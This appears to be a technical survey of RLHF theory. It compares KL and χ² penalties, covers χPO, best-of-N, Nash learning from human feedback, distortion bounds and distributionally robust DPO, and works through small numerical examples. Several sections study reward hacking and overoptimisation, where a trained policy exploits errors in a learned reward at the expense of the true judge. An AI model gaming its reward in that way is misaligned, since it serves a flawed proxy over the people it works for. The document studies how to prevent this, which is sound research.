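The reference policy has a coverage of 1. The number rises as a policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives, so a high number means poor coverage. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives A has a coverage of 1/0.60, or about 1.7, and one that always gives C has a coverage of 100. The KL optimum at β = 1 has a coverage of 18.3, of which C accounts for 17.9.

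Coverage limits how much the reward model's error can grow when the policy moves. If Δ is the gap between the training reward and the true one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|Δ|] ≤ √(coverage(π) · E_ref[Δ²]).

More comparisons between the reference policy's outputs reduce E_ref[Δ²] but not the first factor. The reward-shift term in Tang and colleagues' theorem relies on the same inequality.

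Theorists usually measure an algorithm against a comparator, which is any policy whose performance it might match. Under a single-policy guarantee, the number of comparisons needed depends only on the comparator's coverage, whereas under an all-policy guarantee it depends on the worst coverage among all the policies that training could produce. If the comparator in the example always gives A, the relevant coverage number is 1.7 under the single-policy guarantee and 100 under the all-policy guarantee, so the latter requires about 60 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

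An all-policy guarantee is easy to get, since even an algorithm that maximises the learned reward with no penalty has one. Earlier proofs cited by Huang and colleagues give PPO and DPO no stronger guarantee, at least for a simple class of policies. A single-policy guarantee is much more useful. The reference policy can serve as the comparator, so the trained policy can't be much worse than it, which is the standard of limited harm. The trained policy must also come close to any better policy that the reference policy covers well.

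### The χ² optimum

The χ² penalty targets coverage directly. The objective becomes

E_π[r] − (β/2) · E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²],

and the average of the squared deviation works out as coverage(π) − 1.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective. The quantity r − β(π/π_ref − 1) must therefore be the same for every response that keeps some probability. If all of them do, averaging over the reference policy shows that this common value is E_ref[r], so

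π/π_ref = 1 + (r − E_ref[r])/β.

If this would be negative for a response, that response gets probability zero, and the constant rises above E_ref[r] so that the probabilities still sum to one.

Under the stronger penalty, the ratio of a response's new probability to its original one grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the stronger penalty allows a response to become at most 11 times as likely as before, while a KL penalty allows a factor of about 22,000.

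In the three-response example, the average training reward under the reference policy is 0.65. At β = 1, the formula multiplies A's probability by 1.35, B's by 0.35 and C's by 5.35.

| Penalty | A | B | C | Average training reward | Second judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 2 | 66% | 26% | 8% | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| χ², β = 2 | 71% | 26% | 3% | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| χ², β = 1 | 81% | 14% | 5% | 1.08 | 0.70 |
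| χ², β = 0.65 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 1.31 | 0.77 |
| χ², β = 0.5 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 1.38 | 0.71 |
| χ², β = 0.1 | 59% | 0% | 41% | 2.64 | −0.23 |

The χ² policy at β = 1 and the KL policy at β = 2 have nearly the same training reward, but the second judge's score is 0.70 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The χ² policy gets more of its reward from A, on which the judges agree. The best score at any β is 0.77 with the χ² penalty and about 0.59 with the KL penalty. The χ² penalty doesn't eliminate overoptimisation. Below β = 0.65, B has zero probability under the χ² policy, so lowering β further takes probability from A and reduces the second judge's score.

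Until that point, the change in the second judge's score is exactly Cov_ref(r, j)/β. With a KL penalty, this formula was only an approximation for large β. Here the covariance is 0.123, so the formula gives 0.58 + 0.123 = 0.703 at β = 1, which is the actual score.

The χ² penalty also provides a floor for any second judge. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the growth of the average gap to √((coverage(π) − 1) · Var_ref(Δ)). It follows that, as long as every response keeps some probability, the second judge's score at the χ² optimum is at least

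E_ref[j] + (Var_ref(r) − Var_ref(Δ))/(2β).

At β = 1 this floor is 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the KL policy with nearly the same training reward. This floor requires the gap to have a finite variance, while the KL floor requires a finite average of exp(Δ/β), so this one still applies to many heavy-tailed gaps for which the KL floor fails. But it is below the reference policy's 0.58, so it can't guarantee an improvement over the reference.

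### A one-line change to DPO

A developer could fit a reward model and then train with the χ² penalty by reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues also give a method, χPO, that skips the reward model, as DPO does. DPO's loss for a comparison is −log σ(β log z_w − β log z_l), where z_w and z_l are the ratios π/π_ref for the chosen and rejected responses. χPO replaces each log z with z + log z and clips the resulting difference to a fixed range.

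The term z comes from the χ² penalty and log z from a KL penalty added to it. DPO infers rewards from the optimal policy. This fails with a pure χ² penalty because the optimal policy can give some responses probability zero, and their rewards can't be recovered from it. Since log z goes to minus infinity as z approaches zero, adding it keeps every probability positive. The theory holds for any positive weight on the KL term.

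The change matters most for responses that become much more likely. Suppose the comparisons imply that response A's reward is 10β higher than response B's, and B's probability stays the same. To fit that difference, DPO has to make A 22,000 times as likely as before, while χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ satisfies the following bound for every comparator π* at once, up to a constant factor:

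J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V·e^(2R) · √(coverage(π*) · log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β · coverage(π*) + V²·e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

J is the average true reward, n the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of policies available to training, R the upper limit on true rewards, and V a limit on the reward differences that the policies imply. The middle term accounts for reward lost when the penalty is too strong, and the last for reward lost when it is too weak. With β tuned to the comparator, only the first term matters.

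The proof works because the χ² penalty offsets the reward error of whatever policy training produces. If ε² is the mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs, the trained policy's average error is at most √coverage · ε, which is never more than (β/2) · coverage + ε²/(2β). The penalty cancels the part that depends on coverage, leaving β/2 + ε²/(2β). A KL penalty can't do this because coverage may be very large even when the KL divergence is small.

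The theorem's main assumptions are that the comparisons come from pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the set of policies contains the optimum of the combined χ² and KL objective, and that the implied reward differences are bounded. The factor e^(2R) is large, about 22,000 for R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model, where a large reward difference produces almost unanimous comparisons that reveal little about its size. Tuning β requires the comparator's coverage, which the developer doesn't know. A β chosen without it gives an error proportional to the coverage instead of to its square root.

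The theorem covers a second judge only if J is that judge's average score. The labellers' comparisons would then have to reflect the second judge's preferences, except for sampling noise. Even then, the Bradley–Terry assumption is essential, because Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy guarantees are impossible for general preferences.

A small example from their paper shows how a KL penalty fails when data are scarce. A prompt has four possible responses. The reference policy gives a safe response (true reward 0.5) 50% of the time and a poor one (true reward 0) 49% of the time. It gives each of the other two 0.5% of the time. One of these rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears. Both possible reward models then fit the data equally well, and the developer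 may pick the wrong one.

Nobody could reliably find the excellent response from such data, but the safe response has a coverage of only 2, so matching its score of 0.5 should be possible. At β = 0.1, the KL policy gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time and scores 0.20. A policy with a χ² penalty of the same strength gives that response 3.5% of the time and scores 0.48. With the best β for each, the KL policy scores 0.42 and the χ² policy scores 0.49.

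At β = 0.1, the KL policy also gives both responses that appear in the comparisons less often than the reference policy did. The safe response falls from 50% to 40%, even though labellers are more likely to choose it than the poor one. Several researchers have seen DPO lower the probability of preferred responses in practice.

### When the misjudged response is common

In the three-response example, the χ² penalty helps because the response the judges disagree about is rare. If the reference policy instead gave A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, with the same scores, its average score with the second judge would be 0.10, and the covariance between the two judges' scores would be −1.65.

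No value of β for either penalty now beats leaving the reference policy unchanged. At β = 10, the second judge's score falls to −0.07 with the χ² penalty and −0.09 with the KL penalty. At β = 2, it falls to −0.73 and −1.14, respectively. If A stays at 60% and C takes its extra probability from B, the covariance becomes negative once C passes about 2.1%, long before it reaches 20%.

A shortage of data can't explain a disagreement of this kind. If the reference policy produces C 20% of the time, C appears in 36% of random pairs, and labels from people who disliked it would soon correct the reward model. A large gap that remains after so many comparisons must come from labellers who share a bias or whose preferences differ from the second judge's. The χ² penalty allows the largest increases in probability for responses with high training rewards, and it doesn't treat responses differently when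 judges disagree on them.

### Correlated rewards

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) allow the training reward to be wrong for any reason. They assume only that it has a positive correlation, written c here, with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. Outside that behaviour, the two rewards may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as training that leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. The true reward could also be the score of a judge with different values, so this theory applies more widely than the coverage guarantees.

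Their main theorem measures the gain in each reward in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) · (gain in training reward − √((1 − c²) · χ²)),

where χ² = coverage(π) − 1. A developer can therefore maximise the training reward minus a multiple of √χ². The stronger the correlation, the smaller the multiple.

The paper covers agents that act over many steps, so coverage here applies to the agent's occupancy measure, the distribution of situations it reaches and actions it takes in them. In one example, a simulated insulin controller gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy. Its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. For a model that writes one response to a prompt, there is no difference between comparing actions and comparing occupancy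 measures, and the penalty is the one described above. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

A later paper tightens the bound. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation, and train the policy against it. In the same units, they get

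gain in true reward ≥ c · (gain in training reward) − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − (gain in training reward)²).

In the original three-response example, the correlation between the two judges is 0.34. For the χ² policy at β = 1, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees that the second judge's score rises by at least 0.063. The newer bound guarantees 0.123, which is the actual rise. Maximising the newer bound yields the best χ² policy, which gives A 92% of the time and C 8%. Liu and colleagues also have a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It shows which weights would do the most damage, so a developer can check whether those weights are plausible.

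These bounds can certify an improvement because they use information about the second judge that the floors based on the training reward and the variance of the gap lack. Those floors could not certify an improvement in this example. With C at 20%, the correlation is −0.81, and the theory gives no guarantee.

Estimating the correlation requires scores from the second judge, and a small sample can mislead. If C makes up 1% of reference outputs, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no C, and the two judges would then appear to agree perfectly. A positive correlation across many prompts can also mislead, because both judges may give higher scores on easy prompts than on hard ones while disagreeing about which response to each prompt is better. That disagreement matters because the policy can change its responses but can't choose its prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues say that their theorem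 allows a developer to avoid reward hacking but does not guarantee a gain.

### Guarding against the wrong reward model

The penalties so far depend only on how far the policy has moved. Other methods use several reward models that fit the comparisons and select a policy that does well under the least favourable one.

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, explain why DPO needs such help. If no response appears in more than one comparison, which is usually close to true, DPO's loss reaches its minimum for any policy that gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response some probability, however small. Such a policy can put nearly all of its probability on responses that no labeller saw. This holds for any β, though β affects how quickly training approaches such a policy.

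*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* illustrates the problem with a prompt that has three responses and one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO drives the second response's probability to zero but doesn't determine how the rest is split between the first and third, so the third could get half the probability despite never having been compared. To fix this, the paper adds a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses. In the example, the first response then gets all the probability.

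The paper derives this simple loss from a game between the developer and an adversary who picks an unfavourable reward model that still fits the comparisons. If the order of play doesn't matter, the developer can solve for the policy first, which leaves DPO's loss plus the supervised loss. The paper proves a single-policy guarantee for the game, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

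The order of play doesn't matter if the set of reward models meets a condition similar to convexity, roughly that it also contains mixtures of its members. Huang and colleagues object that language models don't satisfy this condition, and prove that without it the added loss can fail. In their problem with two rare responses, the two candidate reward models are mirror images, and the reference policy gives both responses equally often. Imitating its outputs therefore favours neither model, and training still ends with a policy that bets on one of the rare responses. If the set also contained the average of the two models, which gives each rare response a reward of 0.5, the adversary would choose it and the bet would no longer be worthwhile. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't cover the networks that developers train.

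Fisch and colleagues bring back an explicit reward model. Their method, called distillation, trains the policy so that β log z for one response minus β log z for another equals the difference between their rewards under that model. This gives the policy a finite target and lets it train on unlabelled pairs. With sufficiently varied pairs, it reaches the same optimum as KL-regularised reinforcement learning, so any error in the reward model remains. The pessimistic version uses a family of reward models and maximises the smallest improvement over the reference policy across that family. This amounts to adding another KL term to the distillation loss.

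The protection depends on which models are in the family. Suppose the family in the three-response example contains the training reward and a second model that gives C a score of −2. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the policy with the best worst-case improvement leaves C at 1% and raises A to 80%. This policy scores 0.78 under the second model, compared with −0.38 for the policy trained on the training reward alone. The method still works when C starts at 20%, raising the score under the second model from 0.10 to 0.26.

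In this case the family contained the second judge's own scores. Models fitted to different samples of the same comparisons would differ mainly where data are scarce, and all of them would probably give C a high reward if the labellers liked it. Fisch and colleagues want the family to include at least one reasonable approximation of the true preferences. The developer therefore needs a model without the bias if the comparisons are biased, or some idea of the judge's values if they differ from the labellers'.

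### Caution when choosing among samples

Best-of-N sampling applies a reward model without retraining the policy, by drawing N responses from the reference policy and returning the one with the highest reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain a rare response with an inflated reward. Their bound on the shortfall includes a term √N · ε, where ε is again the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs.

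In the three-response example, best-of-4 returns C only 4% of the time, and the second judge's average score is 0.86, higher than for any χ² policy in the table. With N = 100, best-of-N returns C 63% of the time and the average score drops to −0.90. Finding the right N would require scores from the second judge.

The paper's alternative sets the amount of sampling and the degree of caution separately. It draws N responses to estimate a threshold λ, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, r − λ). The accepted responses approximate the χ² optimum for a chosen β, and beyond a certain point extra samples only improve the approximation. With β tuned, the shortfall against a comparator is at most a constant times √coverage · ε. Huang and colleagues prove that every algorithm with the same information must sometimes fall short by a quarter of √coverage · ε, so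 no other rule can do much better in the worst case.

The proof takes the reward model as given, so the error could have any cause, including a difference in values. But ε then measures how far the second judge's scores are from the reward model's on ordinary outputs. If the two judges value different things, collecting more comparisons from the first won't reduce ε.

### When the reference policy is the obstacle

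Other recent papers argue that the pull towards the reference policy is too strong. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, look at comparisons where the reference policy favours the rejected response. If the reference policy is 20 times as likely to give the rejected response as the chosen one, and training has reduced that ratio to 2.7, the trained policy still favours the rejected response, but DPO at β = 1 gives the comparison only 12% of the maximum weight. Their method treats the reference policy as neutral on such pairs, which raises the weight to 73%. This helps the policy follow the training comparisons but does not address a judge that disagrees with them.

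*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the KL penalty distorts the relation between reward and a user's utility. In its example, the reference policy answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. If the developer uses those values as the reward with β = 1, the trained policy gives the neutral response only 23% of the time, for an average utility of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the neutral response to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

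One paper models the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer moves first by picking a reward between 0 and a limit, and KL-regularised training responds with the policy that is optimal for that reward. The developer does best by giving the maximum reward to every response whose utility is above a threshold and zero to every response below it. For each prompt, the best threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy.

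With two responses, this is the same as weakening the penalty, since the true values with β = 1/3 would produce the same policy. With more responses it differs, because every response above the threshold receives the same reward, however far above it lies. That can accidentally protect against inflated rewards. If we apply the rule to the training reward in the original three-response example with a limit of 2β, A and C are both above the threshold and receive the same reward. C's probability then rises only from 1% to 1.5%, and the second judge's score reaches 0.88. With a limit of 2.5β, the threshold moves above A, so only C receives the reward and the score falls to 0.32.

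Wang and colleagues treat the learned reward as the user's utility and use the limit to control how far the policy can move. In the example, the average training reward rises smoothly as the limit passes the point where A drops out, so a developer who watched only that average would miss the second judge's loss.

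## Theory: populations that no single reward describes

Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, and the evaluation judge is a person picked at random from the population that supplied them. The two judges can still disagree, because the training judge gives each response a single score while people in the population have different preferences.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom ranks three responses consistently. Suppose the responses are a short answer, a detailed answer and a list.

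| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | list | short | detailed |
| Person 2 | detailed | list | short |
| Person 3 | short | detailed | list |

Two of the three prefer the short answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the list, and two prefer the list to the short answer. No reward can agree with all three majorities. If every pair comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, and training on those scores leaves the reference policy unchanged.

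Suppose each person is instead a group of users, with 34% of the population in the group that likes the short answer best and 33% in each of the others. The short answer then has the highest fitted reward. Training with no KL penalty produces only short answers, although 66% of users would rather have the list. If one percentage point of users moves to the group that likes lists best, the policy switches entirely to lists. A KL penalty makes this change smaller. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives all three equally often, the trained policy gives the short answer 38% of the time, the detailed one 33% and the list 29%.

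### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues use a preference model in place of the reward model and extend it from responses to policies, so that P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π is preferred to one from π′. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy with the best worst case:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

This is a game between two players who choose from the same policies. Either player can secure an even split by copying the other, so neither can guarantee more than half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some policy, called the Nash policy, guarantees half against every rival. With groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, it gives the short answer 34% of the time, the list 34% and the detailed answer 32%. Moving one percentage point of users between groups changes each of these figures by at most two points. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026)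 states the guarantee only for rivals that give a single response. A rival that shows several answers and lets the user choose may win more than half.

The version with a KL penalty charges both players for leaving the reference policy. The first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) + β · KL(π′‖π_ref),

and Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy secures a payoff of at least one half, so for every rival π′

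P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + β · (KL(π*‖π_ref) − KL(π′‖π_ref)).

No policy that stays as close to the reference policy beats the equilibrium policy π* in more than half of comparisons. The equilibrium policy's win rate against the reference policy is at least 1/2 + β · KL(π*‖π_ref), so the population prefers it on balance. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split in favour of a short answer, the equilibrium policy at β = 0.1 gives that answer 73% of the time. The lower bound on its win rate is then 51.1%, and the actual win rate is 52.3%.

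The guarantee depends on the preference model matching the judge. If a judge's preference probabilities differ from the model's by up to ρ on any pair, the win rate can be lower by as much as ρ. Improvement is then certain only if β · KL(π*‖π_ref) exceeds ρ, which in the example allows a difference of about one percentage point. Ahmed and colleagues include this uncertainty in the game.

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm, Nash-MD, to find the equilibrium. At each step it blends the current policy with the reference policy, then raises the probability of responses that tend to beat the blend. They prove that after T steps the equilibrium's KL divergence from the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, about 8,000 steps bring this below 0.1 nats. The proof assumes a policy that can set every probability freely, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

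A Nash policy can differ from a reward-maximising one even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In another of their examples, three responses have rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and a constraint forces the policy to give the worst response twice as often as the best. Mixing the worst and best responses in that ratio yields an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle response. But the middle response wins 50.5% of its comparisons with that mixture, so the Nash policy always gives it. A KL penalty can act as a soft version of such a constraint.

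### How much utility comparisons can recover

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much utility, averaged over users, training loses as a result. The economist John Harsanyi gave a classic defence of using average utility as the target, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also adopts that defence. If individuals and society both rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individuals' utilities.

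In the model of Gölz and colleagues, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and chooses x over y with probability σ(κ · (u(x) − u(y))), where κ is the sharpness of choice. At κ = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the method's policy given unlimited data, in the worst case over all populations. Where a KL limit applies, both policies must respect it.

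The analysis uses a hard limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty. Gölz and colleagues prove the two equivalent, in the sense that a policy trained with a penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own divergence. Their bounds follow, with figures for κ = 5 where they can be calculated.

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least 2.53 | at least 2.53 |
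| Nash policy | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Reward-based training, including DPO | between 3.48 and 6.42 | exponential in κ, or unbounded |

The unavoidable factor is (κ/2)(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)). It is about 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.53 at κ = 5 and 5.00 at κ = 10, and it approaches κ/2 as choices become sharper. Noisier choices are more informative about the intensity of preferences, because how often people pick a response then rises almost in proportion to how much better they find it. When choices are sharp, people pick the response they prefer nearly every time, whether they care a great deal or only moderately.

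To prove that no method can avoid this loss, Gölz and colleagues construct a population that splits 50–50 on every comparison. One special response is worth 1 to a minority and nothing to the majority. Every other response is worth a small amount, say 0.01, to the majority and nothing to the minority. With κ = 5, the splits are even when the minority is 2.5% of the population. The special response then has an average utility of 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the 0.0098 of each other response. If there are many responses and each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell which response is special.

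These utilities are tiny, but the problem persists at larger values. If the majority values the ordinary responses at 0.5, every pair again splits evenly with a minority of 46%. The special response then averages 0.46 and the others 0.27, so the ratio is smaller, at 1.72, but the absolute loss is much larger.

With several comparisons from each user, a method could in principle look for patterns in one person's answers. Even then, the lower bound applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to all the others, including reward-based training and the Nash policy. *The Sign Estimator* keeps a single reward and tries to recover only the ordering of responses by the users' average utility. The coin-toss population implies that any such method needs assumptions beyond those of Gölz and colleagues, or more than one comparison per user.

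The Nash policy attains the bound. For any user, the chance of choosing x over y exceeds one half by at most κ · (L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)), where L = 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ is its average slope between 0 and κ. Averaging over users gives the same inequality for average utilities. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy inside the KL limit, so L times its average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's. The best average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's, and L/ℓ equals the unavoidable factor. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the KL limit, and a χ² limit would work equally well.

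Without a KL limit, reward-based training selects the response with the highest average win rate against the other responses in the data. A response can have the highest average because it beats a weak response that is common in the data. At κ = 5, the loss on the worst population is a factor of at least 3.48. For large κ, it is at least about κ, which is twice the loss of the Nash policy.

### Why a KL limit can hurt reward-based training

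The following example, modelled on Gölz and colleagues' proof and again using κ = 5, illustrates the problem. Three responses, D, E and F, appeal to different people, and F makes up nearly all the responses in the comparison data.

| Response | Utility for 96% of users | Utility for the other 4% | Average utility | Share of comparison data | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.192 | 1% | −3.19 |
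| E | 0 | 1 | 0.040 | 1% | −3.08 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.960 | 98% | 0 |

Almost every comparison that involves D or E is against F. D wins 3.7% of these comparisons, and E wins 4.6% because a few users strongly prefer it. When users compare D and E directly, 70% choose D, but that pair makes up only about one in 200 of the comparisons between different responses. One score per response can't fit all three win rates, and the rare pair has little weight in the fit, so the reward model wrongly predicts that E beats D 53% of the time.

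With no KL limit this mistake is harmless, because the policy moves to F, which has both the highest reward and the highest utility. Suppose instead that the reference policy gives D and E about half the time each and almost never gives F. With a KL limit of 0.69 nats, the policy cannot move to F, but it can move all of its probability to either D or E. Reward-based training chooses E, which has an average utility of 0.04, although D's is 4.8 times as high, at 0.192. The Nash policy uses the direct comparisons between D and E, and chooses D.

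The loss grows quickly with κ because a minority of roughly e^(−κ) of the population is enough to put E above D. With the proportions in Gölz and colleagues' proof, D's utility is about 220 times E's at κ = 10.

For this to happen, F must be extraordinarily rare under the reference policy. Its fitted reward is about 3 points above E's, while E leads D by only 0.11. A penalty weak enough to make E 19 times as likely as D would also multiply the odds of F against E by about 10^37. Unless F's probability under the reference policy is around 10^(−40) or less, the policy moves to F and most users are happy. A single long text can easily be that improbable, but it is harder to imagine a whole type of response being that improbable and still making up 98% of the comparison data.

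The example also depends on comparisons between responses very unlike the reference policy's own output. If the developer had drawn the pairs from that policy, most would have been between D and E, and the reward model would have ranked those two correctly. Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit on pairs from a policy reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy, even if the model is wrong about individual pairs. KL-regularised training on the reference policy's own pairs therefore shifts probability towards responses with higher win rates, so the trained policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the reference policy. How much average utility it can lose in that case is an open question.

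The unbounded loss in the table has a different cause, the choice of which pairs to compare. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses in which each narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. At κ = 5, every user values the first response at 0.333. The second is worth 0 to a third of users and 0.488 to the rest, so it wins 50.9% of comparisons although its average utility is only 0.325. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours, the fitted reward rises along the chain while average utility falls towards zero. The KL limit in this construction is loose enough to allow every policy, so it does not cause the loss.

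An evaluation judge can have the same flaw. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, ranked models with a Bradley–Terry fit and sampled new and highly ranked models more often. Its top model need not have the highest average utility.

### Objections to Nash policies

The Nash policy can exclude responses that a minority prefers. In the 60–40 example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.025 raises the share of short answers from 73% to 98%, and with no penalty the policy never gives the long answer. Munos and colleagues argue that Nash policies reflect diverse preferences better than reward-based ones, but their example relies on a cycle. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) examines Smith consistency, which requires a policy to give only responses from the top set, the smallest group whose members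 all beat every response outside it by a majority. The paper gives a condition on the game's payoffs that ensures Smith consistency, and ordinary win probabilities satisfy it. Smith consistency protects the majority against bad responses, but it can also exclude a response that 49% of users prefer to everything else.

High average utility can hide the same problem, which Gölz and colleagues acknowledge in leaving fairness to future work. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies subgroups, which the Nash policy's guarantee does not cover. If half of users value only one response and the other half value only another, any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5, while one that conditions on each user's group can reach 1.

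Their method trains a policy that depends on the user's group membership, which could be recorded in an account setting. It achieves the unavoidable factor in every named group at once, even when groups overlap, measured against the best single policy for each group. No method can improve on that factor in the worst case, because membership may reveal nothing about what people want. If almost everyone in a group shares a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to favour it, the loss in that group nearly disappears. With human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for the Nash policy. Both figures are mild, whereas the theoretical bounds describe the least favourable populations. The developer has to choose the groups in advance and know each user's membership when the model is in use.

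Single-policy guarantees like χPO's are also impossible without the Bradley–Terry assumption. Huang and colleagues prove this with two preference models, each with a Nash policy whose coverage is at most 2. For any method and any number of comparisons, under one of the two models some rival beats the resulting policy at least 53% of the time on average.

In a simpler case, the reference policy produces G and H half the time each and never produces K, and users split evenly between G and H. In one world, K ties with G and always beats H. In the other, K ties with H and always beats G. The safe choice is G in the first world and H in the second, but the observed comparisons are the same in both because they never include K. A policy that mixes G and H equally loses to K 75% of the time, and any other mixture does worse in one of the worlds. Matching G under Bradley–Terry requires only information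 about G, whereas a Nash policy must do at least as well as every other policy head-to-head, including policies that produce responses nobody has compared.

A KL penalty removes K from the game, because any policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives has infinite divergence from it. Rival policies that favour rare responses remain, and the data contain little information about them. Huang and colleagues show that an iterated version of χPO can still find a nearly unbeatable policy if, for every policy, the reference policy's outputs cover some rival that does about as well against that policy as its strongest rival does.

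There is also little evidence so far that Nash training does better in practice. Munos and colleagues compared it with reward-based training on summarisation, but Nash training used a preference model and reward-based training used a reward model. They say the experiment was not meant to show that either method is superior.

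## Theory: training against the worst preference model in a set

A Nash policy is guaranteed to win at least half of its comparisons only when the judge's preferences match the preference model used in training. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces that single model with an ambiguity set, which contains everything within a distance ρ of an estimate. The estimate may be a preference model or a dataset, and the developer chooses how to measure distance from it. The developer then trains the policy to make its worst result over the set as good as possible. Any judge in the set will give the policy a result at least that good.

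When a model is fitted to comparisons, training against the worst preference model in the set moves its predictions towards an even split. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a short answer to a long one, and the ambiguity set contains every share from 55% to 65%. A model that favours the short answer has its highest loss when the fewest labellers prefer that answer, so the worst case is 55%, and the best prediction against it is also 55%. If the set extends down to 50%, the best prediction is 50%.

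Small changes in the prediction can change the policy a lot. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a 60–40 split led to the short answer 98% of the time. A prediction of 55% would reduce that to 88%, and a prediction of 50% would leave the policy where it started.

### Reweighting the comparisons

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, treat DPO's whole dataset as uncertain. One of their methods, KLDPO, solves

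min_π max_{P : KL(P‖P_n) ≤ ρ} E_P[−log σ(β log z_w − β log z_l)].

P_n is the dataset, with equal weight on each of its n comparisons, and P is a reweighted version of it. As before, z_w and z_l are the ratios π/π_ref for the chosen and rejected responses.

The KL divergence in this formula is between two distributions of comparisons, whereas the usual KL penalty is between two policies. The radius ρ limits how far an imagined adversary can reweight the data, and setting it to zero gives ordinary DPO with the same β. Raising β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, as in ordinary DPO, but it doesn't change whose preferences the policy learns.

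The worst-case weight on a comparison with loss ℓ is proportional to exp(ℓ/t), where t is a temperature. In practice the developer sets t instead of ρ, and a lower t means stronger reweighting. Suppose the dataset contains 100 comparisons of the short and long answers, and 60 favour the short one. An ordinary DPO fit predicts a 60% preference for the short answer, with a loss of 0.51 on each majority comparison and 0.92 on each minority one. At t = 1, each minority comparison gets 1.5 times the weight of a majority one, so the two sides have equal total weight. This reweighting lowers the prediction, which brings the losses closer together and shrinks the extra weight. Training settles at a prediction of 55%, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.005 nats.

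Whether this helps depends on why the 40 labellers disagreed. If they represent users whom the developer undersampled, a second judge from that group would want their answers to get extra weight. If they clicked the wrong button, KLDPO amplifies their mistakes. KLDPO gives their answers the same weight in both cases because the losses are the same.

A KL set is also limited to reweighting the comparisons in the dataset, because any distribution that includes an unobserved comparison has infinite divergence from P_n. Most datasets contain only one verdict per pair of responses, so a judge who would reverse that verdict is outside the set at every radius.

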